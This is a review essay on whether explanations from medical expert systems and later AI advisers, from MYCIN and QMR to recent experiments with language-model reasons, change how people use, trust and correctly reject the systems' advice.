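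MYCIN also took too long to use. A physician considering prescribing an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. The developers considered linking the machines but lacked the resources. MYCIN ran on a shared research computer that could not offer a reliable service, and when that computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour.

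Part of the tedium came from the backward reasoning that made the WHY command possible, since a physician who knew the crucial finding had to wait for the program to ask about it. The developers had chosen this method largely because it meant the program did not have to understand free text. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, worked on a subsystem to let physicians volunteer information at the start, but it never worked well enough to include.

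Other reasons had nothing to do with users. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the developers had become more interested in building a better program. They stopped active work on MYCIN in late 1978. Within five years its rules were out of date, partly because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of common infections.

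Nobody offered MYCIN to physicians on the wards, so its fate is weaker evidence about explanations than it may seem. We know only that developers who had argued for explanations throughout the 1970s did not expect explanations to make up for a slow program that few physicians felt they needed.

MYCIN's developers had believed that physicians rejected earlier programs, which relied on statistics alone, largely because those programs gave no explanations. They admitted that this belief rested on intuition and that they could not prove it without controlled studies in a clinic. MYCIN's own history weakens their argument. If slow consultations and a lack of perceived need were enough to keep MYCIN out of the clinic even though it gave explanations, they could also have kept out the earlier programs.

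Statistical programs took their probabilities from records of past patients, and figures from one region may be wrong for patients in another. Shortliffe and Clancey cite work on these geographical differences by de Dombal, whose program at Leeds for patients with acute abdominal pain gave probabilities but no reasons.

### ONCOCIN in the cancer clinic

MYCIN's developers chose the task of their next program, ONCOCIN, to avoid MYCIN's practical problems. ONCOCIN helped physicians manage patients on experimental chemotherapy plans, called protocols, which specified the drugs, doses and tests in detail. Design began in July 1979 with a study of how information moved through Stanford's oncology clinic, and the program went into limited use there in May 1981.

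Physicians already filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit, with the patient's blood counts, side effects and drug doses. ONCOCIN put the same sheet on a screen, so using it replaced existing paperwork. While the physician typed, a second program worked out a recommended treatment in the background, usually finishing by the time the sheet was complete. The physician could accept or change the recommendation.

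Physicians learned to use the program in a 30-minute training session, and a visit to the terminal took five to seven minutes. They could enter facts in any order and leave most items blank, except for the white cell count, the platelet count and recent radiation therapy, which largely determine whether a dose is safe.

The explanations also changed. Physicians had to type a command to see one of MYCIN's rules, but ONCOCIN automatically showed a short justification of whichever dose the cursor was on, in a reserved strip of the screen. ONCOCIN's protocols were written documents that the clinic had already adopted, so a physician who doubted a dose could check it against them. MYCIN's rules came from the judgement of specialists whom the physician might never have met.

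Once the program was in the clinic, physicians complained about other things. They disliked being interrupted for facts that were not on the flow sheet, so the developers moved those questions further down the sheet and made them optional. Physicians also objected to having to explain every small change to a recommended dose, such as when a different pill size was more convenient for the patient. The developers then set a range for each drug within which the program accepted changes without an explanation.

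Adding a printer immediately made the program more attractive. It could then produce a note of the visit for the patient's chart, so physicians no longer had to dictate one. They also had a reason to enter complete data, because the quality of the note depended on what they typed.

None of the complaints the developers describe were about the quality or absence of reasons. The short justifications may have been good enough, or physicians following a protocol may rarely have needed them. The developers mention formal studies of physicians' attitudes, the accuracy of the records and the quality of treatment decisions, but no comparison of versions of the program with and without the justifications.

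ONCOCIN's developers also gave credit to people. A data manager trained the physicians, kept the records current and was available whenever the system was running. The developers thought this role was crucial and warned that the wrong person in it could make the program seem difficult and unwelcome. The oncologists on the research team introduced the program at clinic meetings, where they stressed that the physician made the final decision. Some physicians may have used ONCOCIN because colleagues they respected had helped to build it.

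### INTERNIST-1 and the end of the "Greek Oracle"

INTERNIST-1 had a much broader task than either Stanford program. It was meant to diagnose any problem in general internal medicine, including several diseases in the same patient. Jack Myers, a nationally known diagnostician and former chairman of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh, began the project in the early 1970s with the computer scientist Harry Pople. Randolph Miller joined as a medical student. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how they came to abandon the original idea.

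INTERNIST-1 stored a profile of each disease, with about 85 findings on average. Each finding had an evoking strength, from 0 to 5, for how strongly it suggested the disease, and a frequency, from 1 to 5, for how often patients with the disease had it. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, loss of appetite had an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. Most patients with the disease lose their appetite, but so do patients with many other illnesses, so the finding is almost no help in identifying the cause. A third number rated how important it was to explain the finding. The program scored diseases by how well their profiles matched the patient.

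Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, found programs of this kind often impressive but unsuitable for practical use, partly because they could not explain how they reached a conclusion. The programs also could not follow a disease as it developed, or allow for how one disease or an earlier treatment changes the signs of another disease.

Miller puts more weight on the physician's time. A case took 60 to 90 minutes. The physician had to translate the patient's history into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings, enter them and watch the program work through the case. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run the program directly. The team also came to see that physicians facing a hard case can almost always do some of the diagnosis themselves, and so rarely need a machine to take over the whole problem.

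In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) partly blamed the early programs' failure to win wide acceptance on the ambitious "Greek Oracle" model behind them, in which the physician supplies the facts and waits for an answer.

The successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the disease profiles but ran on a personal computer and answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. A physician could ask which findings best confirmed a suspicion of lupus, or which diseases resembled gout. Given a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. Schwartz and colleagues thought such lists were too long to narrow a diagnosis much, but useful for checking that the physician had not overlooked a possibility.

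QMR could also criticise a diagnosis that the physician proposed. It sorted findings into those the disease explained, those the disease should have produced but the patient lacked, and those nobody had checked yet. If a physician suspected alcoholic hepatitis in a patient with jaundice, QMR might list the jaundice as explained, a normal appetite and temperature as points against the diagnosis, and a liver biopsy as a useful next step.

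These lists set out the evidence against a diagnosis in terms that the physician can check by going back to the patient. MYCIN's rules did this only if the physician went looking. The physician also starts with her own diagnosis, so she compares two opinions from the outset. The design alone does not show whether physicians made fewer errors as a result.

The Pittsburgh project also shows how much computation and knowledge a fuller explanation can require. Schwartz and colleagues hoped for programs that reasoned about the causes of disease, since a computer could turn the steps of that reasoning into an English account of the diagnosis. Myers and Pople had started with a program that reasoned from first principles, but dropped it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. In the 1980s Pople returned to more detailed models of disease. These needed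 a much larger store of knowledge, and Myers, who had already spent ten years on the profiles, remarked that he did not have another century of work left in him.

A program's subject also affected how quickly it went out of date. Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1–3% a year, while the best treatments change within a few years. A small team could therefore keep QMR's disease profiles current for decades, but MYCIN's rules for recommending drugs aged quickly once its developers stopped revising them. An explanation facility displays an outdated rule as clearly as a current one, and a physician who has not followed the literature cannot tell them apart.

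### Were explanations necessary or sufficient?

The four programs differ in nearly everything that might affect their use.

| Program | Reasons shown | Physician's time per use | Where physicians could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Rules, when the physician typed a command | Up to 30–60 minutes | Research and demonstrations only |
| ONCOCIN | Short justification, always on the screen | 5–7 minutes | Stanford oncology clinic, from 1981 |
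| INTERNIST-1 | No account of how it reached its conclusion | 60–90 minutes | Through accounts on a research computer |
| QMR | Findings for and against a diagnosis the physician proposes | Seconds to a few minutes | On a personal computer |

Between MYCIN and ONCOCIN, the Stanford group changed the medical task, the keyboard, the speed, the paperwork and the form of the explanations, and put a trained person in the clinic to help. Any of these changes could account for the difference in use. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the group would have had to run ONCOCIN with the justification strip in some clinics and without it in others, and compare how often physicians used the program and how often they followed wrong advice. None of the four projects made this comparison.

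MYCIN and ONCOCIN support a weaker conclusion, that physicians will not use a program just because it explains itself. ONCOCIN's developers concluded that a program must meet a need, work fast and add nothing to a physician's workload, and found that extra services such as the printed notes greatly increased its appeal. Explanations do not appear in that summary, although a few pages earlier the developers gave the 1981 survey as the reason for their continued research on explanations.

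It is harder to say whether explanations are necessary. Schwartz and colleagues wrote that without them it is "obviously unreasonable" for a physician to rely on a program, since any consultant must justify its conclusions to the physician responsible for the patient. They cited the Stanford survey, but it recorded what physicians said they would demand, while the claim is about what physicians ought to do. Physicians might still use a program without explanations, and some might be right to if they had another way to find out whether it was reliable.

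By 1987, few if any programs were advising physicians, and rule-based programs were in practical medical use only for a few narrow tasks, such as evaluating lung function tests. Most of their successes were outside medicine, such as in tracing faults in telephone lines. Schwartz and colleagues attribute these successes to narrow problems and a tolerance for mistakes, since a missed telephone fault matters less than a missed diagnosis. If they are right, programs spread first where errors did less harm, whether or not anyone could follow the reasoning.

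Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, objected to the standard complaint that no diagnostic program was in widespread use. He wrote that this was true of any single program but misleading, because many diagnostic systems, most of them simple, were in use by then. A present-day example is software that interprets electrocardiograms without giving reasons. Some clinicians compare its output with their own reading of the tracing.

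That comparison may make the program's reasons unnecessary. The clinician has the same tracing as the program and can often see whether the answer fits. A physician with a MYCIN prescription for an unidentified infection had no such quick check, and would have had to judge the rules or wait for the laboratory results. If this is right, the need for an explanation depends on how easily the user can test the advice another way, and evidence from one kind of program will not apply to the other.

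## Experiments with expert systems in the 1990s

None of the projects at Stanford and Pittsburgh compared a program that gave explanations with the same program without them. Researchers began to make such comparisons in the 1990s, with small groups of professionals and students rather than in working clinics. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) observed that since MYCIN, people had assumed that knowledge-based systems (a broader name for expert systems) need to give explanations, although no theory justified this. They proposed that experimenters look for four kinds of effect: on how people use explanations, what they learn, how they perceive the system and what they decide. An explanation can change one of these without changing the others, so users may come to think more highly of a system without making better decisions.

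### Persuading auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995) noted in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* that there was still little evidence that explanation facilities made users more confident in an expert system or more willing to accept its advice. They had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated auditing expert system and studied how explanations changed the auditors' belief in its conclusions.

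The system gave three types of explanation. Suppose it concludes that a client has set aside too little money to cover bills its customers will never pay. A trace shows the facts and rules that led to the conclusion, for example that customers now take 70 days to pay instead of 45 and the client has not increased its reserve. A justification explains why the rule holds, in this case because the longer a bill goes unpaid, the less likely the customer is ever to pay it. A strategy explanation describes the plan of the investigation, such as why the system looked for late payments before false invoices. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands produced only traces.

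Ye and Johnson found that explanations could make the system's advice more acceptable, and that justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. This agrees with Teach and Shortliffe's earlier advice that a program should justify its advice persuasively.

Success in this experiment meant that the auditors believed the system more. An auditor might have done so because she compared the justification with what she knew about slow payers and found that it held up, or just because she found it reassuring that the system had a reason. To tell which happened, an experimenter would have to attach justifications to both right and wrong conclusions and compare the changes in belief.

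Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where, as in auditing, decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. An auditor who accepts a wrong conclusion may not find out for a long time. Justifications may therefore be persuasive in the fields where mistakes are hardest to catch.

### Explained probabilities in anaesthesia

MYCIN's developers had blamed the failure of earlier statistical programs largely on their lack of explanations. According to Suermondt and Cooper's *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (1993), developers of rule-based systems often claimed that reasoning with probabilities was difficult or even impossible to explain. Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE, a program that tried to explain it.

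INSITE explained the results of belief networks. A belief network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When someone enters findings, the network recalculates the probabilities of the other variables. The experiment used ALARM, a network of 37 variables describing the heart and lungs, which calculated the probabilities of several emergencies from monitor readings taken during surgery. High airway pressure might, for example, raise the probability of a blocked breathing tube from 2% to 40%. INSITE could then show which findings had raised or lowered that probability, which had mattered most and through which chain of variables they had acted. It displayed this as a diagram, with generated text for more detail.

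The participants were six anaesthesia residents at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto and seven fourth-year medical students who had completed at least one placement in anaesthesia. Each assessed ten cases, with a short description of the patient and the operation and nine monitor readings for each case. They first wrote down their possible diagnoses, the reasons for them and what they would do next. They then used the computer and answered the same questions again. In half of the cases, they saw only ALARM's probabilities, and in the other half they could also ask INSITE to explain them. Suermondt and Cooper randomly chose which half came with explanations. There were 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without. An anaesthesiologist who had not worked on either program judged whether each diagnosis was correct.

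| Change after using the computer, or rating of it | ALARM only | ALARM with explanations | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of the diagnosis list grew | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wrong share of the diagnosis list shrank | 13 | 16 | not given |
| New wrong diagnosis added | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Confidence rose | 19 | 31 | below 0.05 |
| Confidence fell | 10 | 4 | same test as above |
| Advice rated better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 | not significant |
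| ALARM's model rated too simple | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |
| Presentation rated better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |

The main benefit of explanations was that participants who had them almost never added a wrong diagnosis after using the computer. ALARM gave probabilities for several emergencies, so participants without explanations could adopt a wrong diagnosis from the screen even when the right one was at the top.

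The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The tests treat the 130 assessments as independent, but they came from only 13 people. The two p-values for wrong diagnoses also match one-sided tests, which consider only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests on the same counts give about 0.03 and 0.06. Suermondt and Cooper called the experiment a pilot study.

Unlike Ye and Johnson, they measured whether participants' diagnoses were right. But to avoid misleading anyone, they used only cases in which ALARM gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability. They acknowledged that better performance in their study therefore meant closer agreement with the program. When a program is always right, any explanation that makes people follow it more will improve their accuracy, even if it only persuades them.

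Suermondt and Cooper thought that the explanations made ALARM's probabilities understandable, and therefore more credible, to participants who had initially disagreed with its correct conclusions. They thought that participants who already agreed became more confident because the explanations confirmed their view. When the program is wrong, a physician who had rightly disagreed might drop her objection after reading a plausible chain of reasoning, and one who had made the same mistake as the program would feel surer of it. The anaesthesiologist who rated participants' confidence looked at how difficult and invasive their planned actions were, so in a real operation more confidence could mean going ahead sooner with the wrong treatment.

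Participants also found ALARM's model too simple in more cases when they had seen explanations (24 against 14). Suermondt and Cooper called this difference significant, although its p-value of 0.10 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They suggested that the explanations had revealed how many possibilities the network left out. If so, explanations could help a physician recognise an unusual case the program was not built to handle. The experiment included no such cases, and the first question Suermondt and Cooper listed for future research was whether explanations of misleading conclusions would create false confidence or let users reject the advice.

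They also asked whether clinicians at work would use the explanations or accept the computer's conclusions without them. Explanations took extra computing time, and users might not think them worth the wait.

### When users ask for reasons

Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed studies, mainly of knowledge-based systems, and concluded that explanations matter to users in three circumstances: when something in the output seems anomalous, when users want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. Users do not use explanations that take "too much" effort to get. They therefore recommended showing explanations automatically if this could be done unobtrusively, providing links to them otherwise, and fitting them to the case at hand. ONCOCIN had shown its justifications automatically since 1981.

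The finding about anomalies matters when the advice is wrong, because users who request explanations only when surprised will tend to miss the errors they are least equipped to notice. A specialist who expects a bacterial infection and reads "viral" on the screen will want to know why. A student with no expectation sees nothing odd and may not ask. An automatic display shows the student the reasons too, but she may still not know enough to find the fault in them.

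Surprise can also be a sign that the program has made a mistake. Suermondt and Cooper listed several causes of surprise, including conflicting findings, a chain of reasoning the user does not understand, and a disagreement between the user and the people who built the program. In the last case the user may be right, and an explanation that only removes her surprise would also remove her best warning of the mistake.

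Gregor and Benbasat concluded that well-designed explanations improve performance and learning and give users a more positive view of a system. They recommended explanations that follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. In the tetracycline example, the claim is that this patient should not get the drug, the data are that she is six years old, and the warrant is the rule about children under eight. The backing, which MYCIN lacked, is the harm the drug does to growing teeth. Gregor and Benbasat expected explanations with adequate justification to be more persuasive and to increase trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance.

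Their review thus counted both better performance and greater agreement as benefits, although agreement helps only when the system is right. Toulmin's model also includes rebuttals, the circumstances in which the warrant does not apply. A rebuttal to the tetracycline rule might be that the child has a dangerous infection that no other available drug can treat. A program that stated such exceptions would give users grounds to reject its advice as well as to accept it.

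### Agreement with wrong advice

In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) studied why people sometimes accept an expert system's mistakes. Of his 71 participants, 36 agreed with the system's incorrect advice every time, and the other 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, did worse on questions about what they had read and thought the cases were easier.

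Dijkstra interpreted these results with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology. According to the theory, people weigh a message's arguments if they are able and motivated to think about the message, and otherwise rely on cues such as the apparent expertise of the source. Dijkstra concluded that the participants who always agreed had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system.

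The pattern fits the theory, but the participants' own behavior determined which of the two groups they were in. Lack of effort may have caused the agreement, or some participants may have known too little to see any difficulty, and so both agreed and made little effort. To test whether more effort would have prevented errors, an experimenter would have to get randomly chosen participants to work harder, perhaps by having them solve each case before seeing the advice. Agreement also overstates reliance if some participants would have made the same mistake alone.

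If Dijkstra is right, better explanations would have done little for about half of his participants, because they were not examining the advice closely enough to benefit. Suermondt and Cooper's participants had to write out their diagnoses and reasons before they used the computer, which made them think about each case first. Users under less pressure to form their own view might not check even a good explanation for flaws.

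An earlier experiment suggests that these users may have been relying on their beliefs about computers. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, gave 84 participants advice attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. Although the arguments were the same, participants considered expert systems more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and written as production rules, the if-then format that MYCIN used. Dijkstra and colleagues concluded that users do not always judge such advice by its contents, because their beliefs about computers can persuade them.

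The rule format that let MYCIN's users check a conclusion also made problems seem easier, at least when combined with the expert system label. In the 1999 experiment, participants who accepted every mistake also thought the cases were easier. The two results come from different comparisons, and neither shows that rules cause people to accept errors. But they raise the possibility that an explanation can reassure people who never use it to check anything.

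*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites the two experiments as evidence that people agree more with an argument when it comes from an expert system, and that this preference lasts after they see the system make a mistake. The main result of the 1999 experiment cannot show a preference for computers over human advisers, because it compares people who received advice from the same expert system. Participants who hardly studied the advice may also never have noticed that it was wrong. Logg and colleagues also cite influential experiments in which people turned to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. Both sets of results could be true if people lose faith in a system only over the errors they notice.

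### When acceptance is a reasonable goal

Klein and Jiang (1999), in *User perception of expert system advice*, observed that expert systems were a major investment for companies and would pay off only if people used the advice. They studied whether novice decision makers saw value in a system and might come to view it favourably. Acceptance makes most sense as a goal for novices, since a good system may well be right more often than they are.

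Ten years earlier, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) used probability theory in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* to work out when advice helps. They concluded that the value of a fallible aid depends heavily on whether the user can tell when the aid, or the user alone, is likely to be wrong. A user who cannot do this does worse by considering the advice and sometimes rejecting it than by following a simpler policy.

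Suppose a person would be right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the program is right in 80. They disagree in 30 cases, and the program is right in 20 of these and the person in the other 10. A person who switches to the program's answer in a random half of the disagreements gains 10 right answers and loses 5 on average, for a score of 75. Always switching would give 80. A person who could recognise every error by the program would switch only in the 20 disagreements where the program is right, and would score 90.

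The score can also fall below 70. If the person switches in only 6 of the 20 cases where the program is right but in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong, she scores 68. Lehner and colleagues showed that this can easily happen, even when the program alone performs much better than the person.

An explanation that only makes people switch to a program's answer more often helps them if the program is more accurate than they are and harms them if it is less accurate. A company that knows its program outperforms its novices could therefore reasonably use explanations to encourage acceptance, at least in ordinary cases. Ye and Johnson's auditors were practising professionals, so the system may not have been more accurate than they were. Whether believing it more would have helped them depends on that comparison, and on whether the justifications persuaded them more when the system was right than when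 it was wrong.

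## Experiments with members of the public

Suermondt and Cooper tested their explanations on 13 people, and Ye and Johnson tested theirs on 20. Online marketplaces for small paid tasks, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, have since let researchers hire hundreds or thousands of participants at a time. Few of these participants have relevant training, so experimenters choose tasks that need little, such as deciding whether a beer review is favourable or guessing what an apartment sold for.

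In the usual design, a participant decides on a case alone, sees the program's advice with or without reasons, and decides again. The experimenter knows the right answer to every case and picks the cases so that the advice is wrong in, say, a quarter of them. For example, a participant might judge a review favourable, then switch after seeing that the program classified it as unfavourable. The experimenter can then tell that the advice changed her mind and whether her new answer is right.

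Many experimenters show the advice at once, as most software does, without first asking people to decide on their own. They can't tell who would have agreed with the program anyway, but they can still measure the effect of explanations by randomly assigning people to see the same advice with or without an explanation. If people accept 50% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40% without, the explanations caused the difference, apart from chance.

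### Reviews and law school questions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) started from eight earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. People using the program did not beat the program alone in any of them. In one study, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the program, which scored 87.0% by itself. When a program is that much better than its users, they can raise their score just by deferring to it.

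Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the program was about as accurate as people, and recruited 1,626 participants. Some judged whether each of 50 reviews of beers or books was mostly positive or mostly negative. The program got 84% of these right, and people in a pilot study got about 86%. Others answered 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which the program scored 65% and pilot participants 67%. Participants were paid for each right decision, and those judging reviews got a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the program.

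Everyone who received advice also saw the program's confidence in its answer, and some people also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had counted most towards the answer, which the researchers found with LIME. For law questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument for the answer.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the advice and the confidence figure. That was better than the program's 84%, so they achieved complementary performance, as people also did on the other two tasks. Adding the highlighted words gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly change accuracy on the book reviews or law questions either. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

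The confidence figure probably left the explanations little to add. In each set of 50 reviews, the program was wrong on 7 of the 25 cases where it was less confident and on only 1 of the other 25. A participant who took extra care over the less confident half would have done so on 7 of the program's 8 mistakes. The highlighted words and the law arguments, by contrast, always supported the program's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers' preparation book explained only the correct answers to the law questions, so one of them wrote an argument in the same style for each wrong answer.

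Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting words that supported the opposite answer whenever the program was unsure. People agreed less often with the doubtful advice, but their decisions were no more accurate. A participant who rejects a wrong answer to a law question gains only by picking the right one from those that remain.

The book reviews were an exception. When the program misjudged one, people did about 5% better with highlighted words than with the confidence figure alone. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people usually judged correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned the right answer after every review, saw the program make obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less. Professionals rarely find out so quickly whether a program was right.

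### Showing people the model itself

Highlighted words are post-hoc explanations, which can misdescribe the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. The model predicted the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York by multiplying each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adding up the results. Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the display.

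In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people were divided among the four displays and a group with no model. They practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each of these, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

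Participants who saw the model's numbers corrected these predictions less than those who did not, even though the numbers should have made the mistake easy to understand. If the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and ignores bedrooms, for example, anyone who notices that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms can see why the prediction is too high. On the ordinary apartments, people followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the complex, hidden one, although the model was more accurate than they were. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

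Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had overloaded people with information. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. Among these participants, those who saw the numbers corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who did not. Apparently, the extra detail had made the unusual layout easier to miss, but people could still correct the model once they noticed it.

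The visible numbers, like MYCIN's rules, described the program's computation exactly, but they were not a checkable explanation for someone working through a list of apartments with no particular reason to suspect the last two.

### Ratings, confidence and proxy tasks

The participants who saw the simple model's numbers were the best at guessing what it would predict, so an experimenter who had measured only this would have judged the display a success. Guessing a program's output is a proxy task, a stand-in for the decision the researcher cares about. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warned in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that such tasks, and ratings such as trust, can mislead researchers about how well people decide with a program's help.

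The survey at the end of Bansal and colleagues' experiment illustrates the problem with ratings, because the groups that found their display more useful did not make significantly better decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the program's assistance useful when a person had chosen the highlighted words and the display adapted to the program's confidence, compared with 57% when they saw only the confidence figure. On the law questions, the corresponding figures were 63% and 45%.

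Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of a program's advice from the effect of an explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one panel missing. Participants chose an answer, then saw the program's answer and could revise their own. They then saw an explanation, either a heat map or a paragraph written by a language model, and could revise again.

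| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the program's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate but no more confident after seeing the program's answer. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. The third stage always included an explanation, however, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from considering the same puzzle again. People could also adopt the program's answer before reading the reasons for it, which leaves an explanation less opportunity to change decisions than when it arrives with the advice.

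### Written reasons and persuasive wording

Language models have made it easy to attach written reasons to any advice. In the used-car experiment of Mishra and colleagues, each participant judged 16 listings. Adding written reasons raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

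Without reasons, these participants followed 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. With reasons, the gap between these rates grew from 9.9 to 12.3 points, but this slight improvement could be due to chance. The experiment was also less able to detect a change in how people treated wrong advice than right advice, because it included three times as many decisions with right advice.

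Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the program's separate verdicts based on a car's photographs and on its specifications. People followed the combined advice more often when they could see that the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Seeing the separate verdicts lowered the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

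*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive wording makes people decide worse. The 320 participants read a short table of facts about a person and judged either whether that person earned more than a certain income or, if the person was a student, whether they would pass a course. A language model supplied a prediction, either alone or with a paragraph explaining it in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

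The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the wording became more persuasive, but it did not change significantly. People followed the predictions significantly more often with the neutral paragraph than with no paragraph. The increase was only marginal with the somewhat persuasive paragraph, and reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive one, possibly because its exaggerated language put people off. An ordinary explanation may therefore persuade people more than one that is obviously trying to persuade them.

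In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people with explanations relied more on both right and wrong predictions, and that wrong predictions accounted for much of the increase. This could explain why accuracy did not change. The extremely persuasive paragraphs also slowed people down, even though timing started only once the whole paragraph was on the screen.

### Placebo explanations and the evidence behind advice

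A placebo explanation looks like a reason but adds no information. The idea comes from psychology, where Ellen Langer and colleagues studied it in 1978. Malin Eiband and colleagues applied it to intelligent systems in 2019. If people respond to a placebo as they do to a real explanation, they are responding to the presence of a reason rather than its content.

*Show me the evidence*, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants. Each saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model gave a verdict on each claim, along with a figure for how certain it was, and half of the verdicts were wrong. One group read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the model's degree of certainty. The control group's "explanation" was close to a placebo, a sentence that only repeated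 the verdict and the certainty figure.

People in the control group still reported using this sentence in 34% of their decisions, compared with about 60% in the groups given real reasons. They rated its usefulness at 4.70 out of 7, against 5.12 for the reasons for the verdict and 4.98 for the reasons for the certainty. Some of them may have ticked "AI explanation" because they had used the certainty figure in the sentence, so the 34% may not be purely a placebo effect. Even so, the small gap in ratings shows that a good score on such a scale may mean little.

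Participants could also open the two documents that the model had used. In three trial sessions, people had to decide whether a claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the program. Warren and colleagues therefore changed the question to whether to use the program's verdict or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

In the control group, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given real reasons. Participants may have treated the reasons as a summary and read less. Their decisions were not measurably worse: they accepted 39% of the wrong verdicts when given reasons for the verdict and 32% when given reasons for the certainty, compared with 36% in the control group, and the differences were not significant.

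In earlier studies of chatbots that link to their sources, few people (10–28%) followed the links. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the documents were one click away on the same screen, and all but three participants opened at least one. Opening the documents did not ensure that participants could judge them. The documents did not name their sources, so participants looked for other signs of reliability and sometimes found a document more credible because it contained statistics.

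### Where written reasons helped

Cohen and colleagues also gave ten law school questions to 80 people, with advice that was right 60% of the time. People scored 48.5% when they saw only the program's answer and 55.5% when they also saw the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. With reasons written by a language model, they scored 72.5%, above the program's own 60%. With these reasons, people followed more of the right advice and recovered from more of the wrong advice.

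| Experiment | Explanation | Followed right advice | Did not follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars (Mishra and colleagues) | None | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| | Written reasons | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Fact-checking (Warren and colleagues) | Verdict repeated | 72.8% | 64.5% |
| | Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 60.5% |
| | Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| Law questions (Cohen and colleagues) | None | 62.5% | 27.5% |
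| | Expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| | Language model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% |

For the law questions, the last column counts only people who rejected the wrong answer and also chose the right one.

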